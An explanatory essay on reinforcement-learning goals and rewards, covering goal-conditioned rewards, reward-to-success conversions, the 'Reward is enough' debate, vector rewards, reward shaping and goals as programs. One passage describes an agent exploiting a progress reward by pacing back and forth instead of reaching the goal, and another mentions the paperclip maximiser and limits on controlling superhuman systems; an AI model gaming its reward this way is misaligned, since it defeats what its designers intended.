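No Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, but a reward that also takes a goal as input can. Suppose the goals are left, right, up and down, and the reward is 1 for each move in the goal's direction and 0 for any other move. This reward depends only on the current move and the goal, so it is Markov when the goal is treated as part of the state. The best policy for each goal always moves in that goal's direction.

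The goal determines the agent's direction, as the last move did when we added it to the state. But whoever gives the command now chooses that direction beforehand, instead of the agent choosing it when it first moves.

The same method works for any set of acceptable policies that choose one fixed action in each state. The designer gives each policy its own code and rewards the actions that policy would take. "Press different buttons in rooms A and B" needs two codes, one for each way of matching the two buttons to the rooms. In general, the designer may need a separate code for every acceptable policy and must work out all the policies in advance. The direction example avoids this work because one short rule defines all four rewards.

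A goal that stays fixed during an attempt can't record what happens along the way. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. The paper's algorithms learn an automaton to track such conditions. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that a reward machine, which is also an automaton, can't count how many times the agent has reached a state, so it couldn't check whether an agent had visited both ends of the corridor equally often over an unlimited time.

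When objectives have different discounts, the agent may have to remember how their relative weights have changed. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to speed, with a discount of 0.5, and battery life, with a discount of 0.9. Three steps later, the agent can gain two units of speed or one of battery life. Valued from the start, the speed is worth 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25 and the battery life 0.9³ = 0.729, so battery life is the better choice. An agent that ignored the elapsed time and weighted them equally again would compare 2 with 1 and choose speed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that remembering one number per objective is enough to prevent such reversals. If the policy receives the weights as its goal, this input has to change during the attempt.

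### Turning a reward into a goal

The conversion also works in the other direction. Any discounted reward problem with bounded rewards can become a problem of reaching one state:

1. Rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
2. After each action, let the process continue with probability γ and end with probability 1 − γ.
3. If it ends, send the agent to a "success" state with probability equal to the reward for that action, and otherwise to a "failure" state. The agent stays there permanently.

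The process gets as far as step t with probability γᵗ, ends there with probability 1 − γ, and then leads to success with probability rₜ. Adding up all the steps gives

P(success) = E[ (1 − γ)r₀ + (1 − γ)γr₁ + (1 − γ)γ²r₂ + … ] = (1 − γ)V

With a reward of 0.5 per step and a discount γ of 0.9, the value V is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the chance of success is (1 − γ)V = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Since 1 − γ is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest value is also the most likely to succeed.

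Rescaling needs care when an episode can end early. Suppose the corridor agent gets −1 per step until it reaches cell 5. Adding 1 makes every step before arrival worth 0. If the rewards stopped on arrival, the agent would earn nothing whether it arrived or not, so it must keep collecting the rescaled reward of 1 after it arrives. From cell 1, it earns 0 for four steps and 1 on every later step, so V is 0.9⁴/0.1 = 6.561 and the chance of success is 0.6561, which is the value of cell 1 for goal 5 in the original table. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with rewards between 0 and 1 and an end state worth 0, so it needs no shift.

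The conversion lets an agent with graded rewards use methods that need a yes-or-no outcome, such as imitating successful attempts. But a yes-or-no outcome carries less information. In the example, the original agent would see a reward of 0.5 at every step, while an agent that saw only success or failure would need about 2,500 attempts to estimate its 50% chance with a standard error of one percentage point. The success state is also an artificial goal, the winning outcome of a lottery whose odds are set by the rewards, so it doesn't explain why those rewards were the right ones.

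Both conversions change the environment. One adds the goal to the state, and the other adds random endings and two new states. *GCHR* (2025) changes the environment less, by holding the agent at the goal once it arrives.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, look for a translation from logical goals to rewards that works whatever the transition probabilities are, since a learner doesn't know them. They prove that no such translation to discounted rewards covers all temporal-logic goals if the environment is left unaltered, even with a reward machine's memory.

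With a fixed discount, a reward can fail to capture even an objective as simple as "reach the goal at some point." Suppose an agent can take a short route, which leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a trap, or wait at a door that opens onto the goal with an unknown probability q at each step. If q is 0, the agent should take the short route, so the reward must make that route worth more than waiting forever. If q is even slightly above 0, the agent should wait, because the door will almost surely open eventually. But a tiny q hardly changes the discounted value of waiting, so the short route is still worth more and the agent wrongly takes it.

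A long-run average reward handles this case. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and can stay there, waiting averages 1 and the short route averages 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) translates temporal-logic goals into average rewards without using the transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues also consider changes a learner can make without knowing those probabilities, such as tossing a coin after each step. They prove that even with such changes, no conversion of "reach the goal at some point" or "never enter an unsafe state" into a discounted reward guarantees that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the goal. Converting a discounted reward into a success state avoids this problem, because a policy whose value is ε below the best has a chance of success only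 (1 − γ)ε below the best. Goal-conditioned agents usually avoid it too, because their designers reward reaching the goal soon rather than reaching it at any time.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The paper distinguishes this claim, which is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing any one reward, from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals that rewards can represent. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location.

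Silver and colleagues treat many goals as subordinate to a single reward. General intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts, and they argue that maximizing one reward in a rich enough environment would already require this ability. An animal, for example, has to forage, fight and flee to satisfy one overall drive. They expect the exact reward to matter little, and suggest that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn about tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

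*Reward is enough* (2021) includes AlphaZero in its practical evidence, because AlphaZero learned openings, endgames and other skills from a reward for winning or losing board games. The paper presents the extension to general intelligence as a conjecture and does not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it rather than provide specific evidence. Hindsight relabelling offers some support for the idea that many goals can serve one, since it helped Andrychowicz and colleagues' robots even when every attempt had the same goal. That support is limited because the researchers built the use of other goals into the algorithm.

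Silver and colleagues argued that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that intelligent agents need several rewards, kept separate as a vector, and that no weighting selects certain compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, but at least one of the other two policies scores 5 or more.

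Like Skalse and Abate, they add that a scalar reward can't represent strict priority for one objective. This is a problem when scores vary continuously, but not always when they are discrete. Suppose a robot chooses among policies with whole-number safety scores and speed scores between 0 and 10. Weighting safety by 11 and speed by 1 then always puts safety first.

The two groups also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case of reward maximisation. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vector rewards also work for scalar rewards, but not the reverse. They also argue that an agent that observes several rewards can prepare for a change of goal by learning about other goals in advance, which an agent that observes only one scalar can't do.

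Goal-conditioned learning supports both positions in part. The corridor agent maximises one scalar reward at a time. But when it updates its values for all five goals after a single move, it uses five rewards, which form a vector. The extra rewards prepare it to switch from goal 5 to goal 4 without further training.

Vamplew and colleagues' biological argument is less decisive. They observe that animals have separate drives, that food becomes more valuable with hunger, and that pain requires a faster response than hunger. A scalar reward can allow for much of this if the state includes how hungry or injured the animal is. They accept that an agent with one external reward could develop several internal ones, as evolution produced animals with many drives by selecting only for reproduction. But they think it is more practical to design several objectives than to rely on an agent to develop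 them itself.

Their other concern is safety. They compare the pebble collector to the superintelligent agent in a well-known thought experiment, which uses all available resources to make paperclips. With separate objectives, they argue, people could inspect and adjust the trade-offs an agent makes, though they acknowledge this wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system.

### Values that may not be comparable

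An agent with a vector of rewards still has to make a choice, and sometimes there may be no correct way to balance the entries. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as mass or length. There may also be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Anyone who neither prefers one option in such a pair nor is indifferent between them violates the completeness axiom.

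A defender of the axiom could reply that people do choose between such things, and that their choices reveal either a preference or indifference. But someone who is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should prefer the walk if a small gift comes with it, so anyone who still doesn't prefer the walk was not indifferent.

A goal input lets the designer postpone this comparison. A robot could learn to accompany someone on a walk and to make breakfast without anyone ranking the two. Whoever gives the command then has to choose between them, and the robot's training doesn't help with that choice. If the network has too little capacity to learn both tasks well, the comparison comes earlier, because the weight given to each task in training determines which one it learns better.

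Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want researchers to recognise what the axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they don't suggest abandoning rewards. They add that preferences are only one way to describe goals.

### The form and meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They compare reward to the syntax of a sentence, and take its meaning to be a preference among policies. Two rewards can therefore differ in form but express the same preference. The corridor's two rewards, 1 on arrival and −1 per step until arrival, are an example.

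Rewarding progress can accidentally change what a goal means. Abel and Ho imagine someone who wants to run a marathon in under four hours and rewards each improvement on the previous day's time. Without a penalty for getting slower, the best plan is to alternate between getting faster and getting slower forever. The same thing happens in the corridor if the agent gets an extra reward of 1 for every step towards cell 5. Starting in cell 1, it earns about 4.10 by walking to the goal but about 5.26 by pacing between cells 1 and 2.

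A 1999 result by Ng and colleagues gives a safe form for the extra reward: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state. Let Φ be minus the distance to cell 5. The move from cell 1 to cell 2 then earns an extra 1.3, and the move back loses 0.6. Over a whole attempt from cell 1, the discounted extra rewards add up to 4 for every policy, including one that never arrives, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

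The scale of the reward, which doesn't matter for a single goal, acts as a weight when a network has to divide its capacity among several. If a designer multiplies all the rewards for goal 5 by ten, the preference among ways of reaching cell 5 doesn't change, but failure at goal 5 counts ten times as much in the average over goals.

The form of a goal can also affect how easy it is to plan for. Abel and Ho point out that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for similar behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

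### Goals as programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied goals that people invent. They showed participants a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They then translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs that take a record of someone's behaviour and return a score. A program might award points for throwing a ball from the rug into a bin.

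Many of the games involved a sequence of events, and many had parts in common. Of the 126 distinct structures in the programs, the five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences, and 63 appeared only once. The researchers built a model that recombines such parts into new games. In 892 ratings by 100 people, generated games similar in type to the human ones scored statistically indistinguishably from the human games. The raters found generated games of new types less human-like and less fun.

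This supports part of Sutton's idea, since each program turns behaviour into a numerical score. But the score isn't generally a Markov reward, so the researchers' interpreter converts each program into a kind of reward machine.

Engineers also use programs to specify goals for robots. *InterEvolve* (2026) divides a humanoid robot's task into stages, each with its own reward code, completion condition and optional memory. A stage can continue until its condition holds, run out of time or return to an earlier stage. The system edits these programs and evaluates each edit by the robot's resulting behavior. The program thus provides the memory that a fixed goal input lacks and changes the reward as the task progresses.

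The 98 games can't show that every human goal is a program, because participants had to include a scoring system and the researchers excluded games that were unclear or required too much subjective interpretation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They suggest representing such a goal as a probability distribution over several programs, but someone would again have to decide how much weight to give each one.
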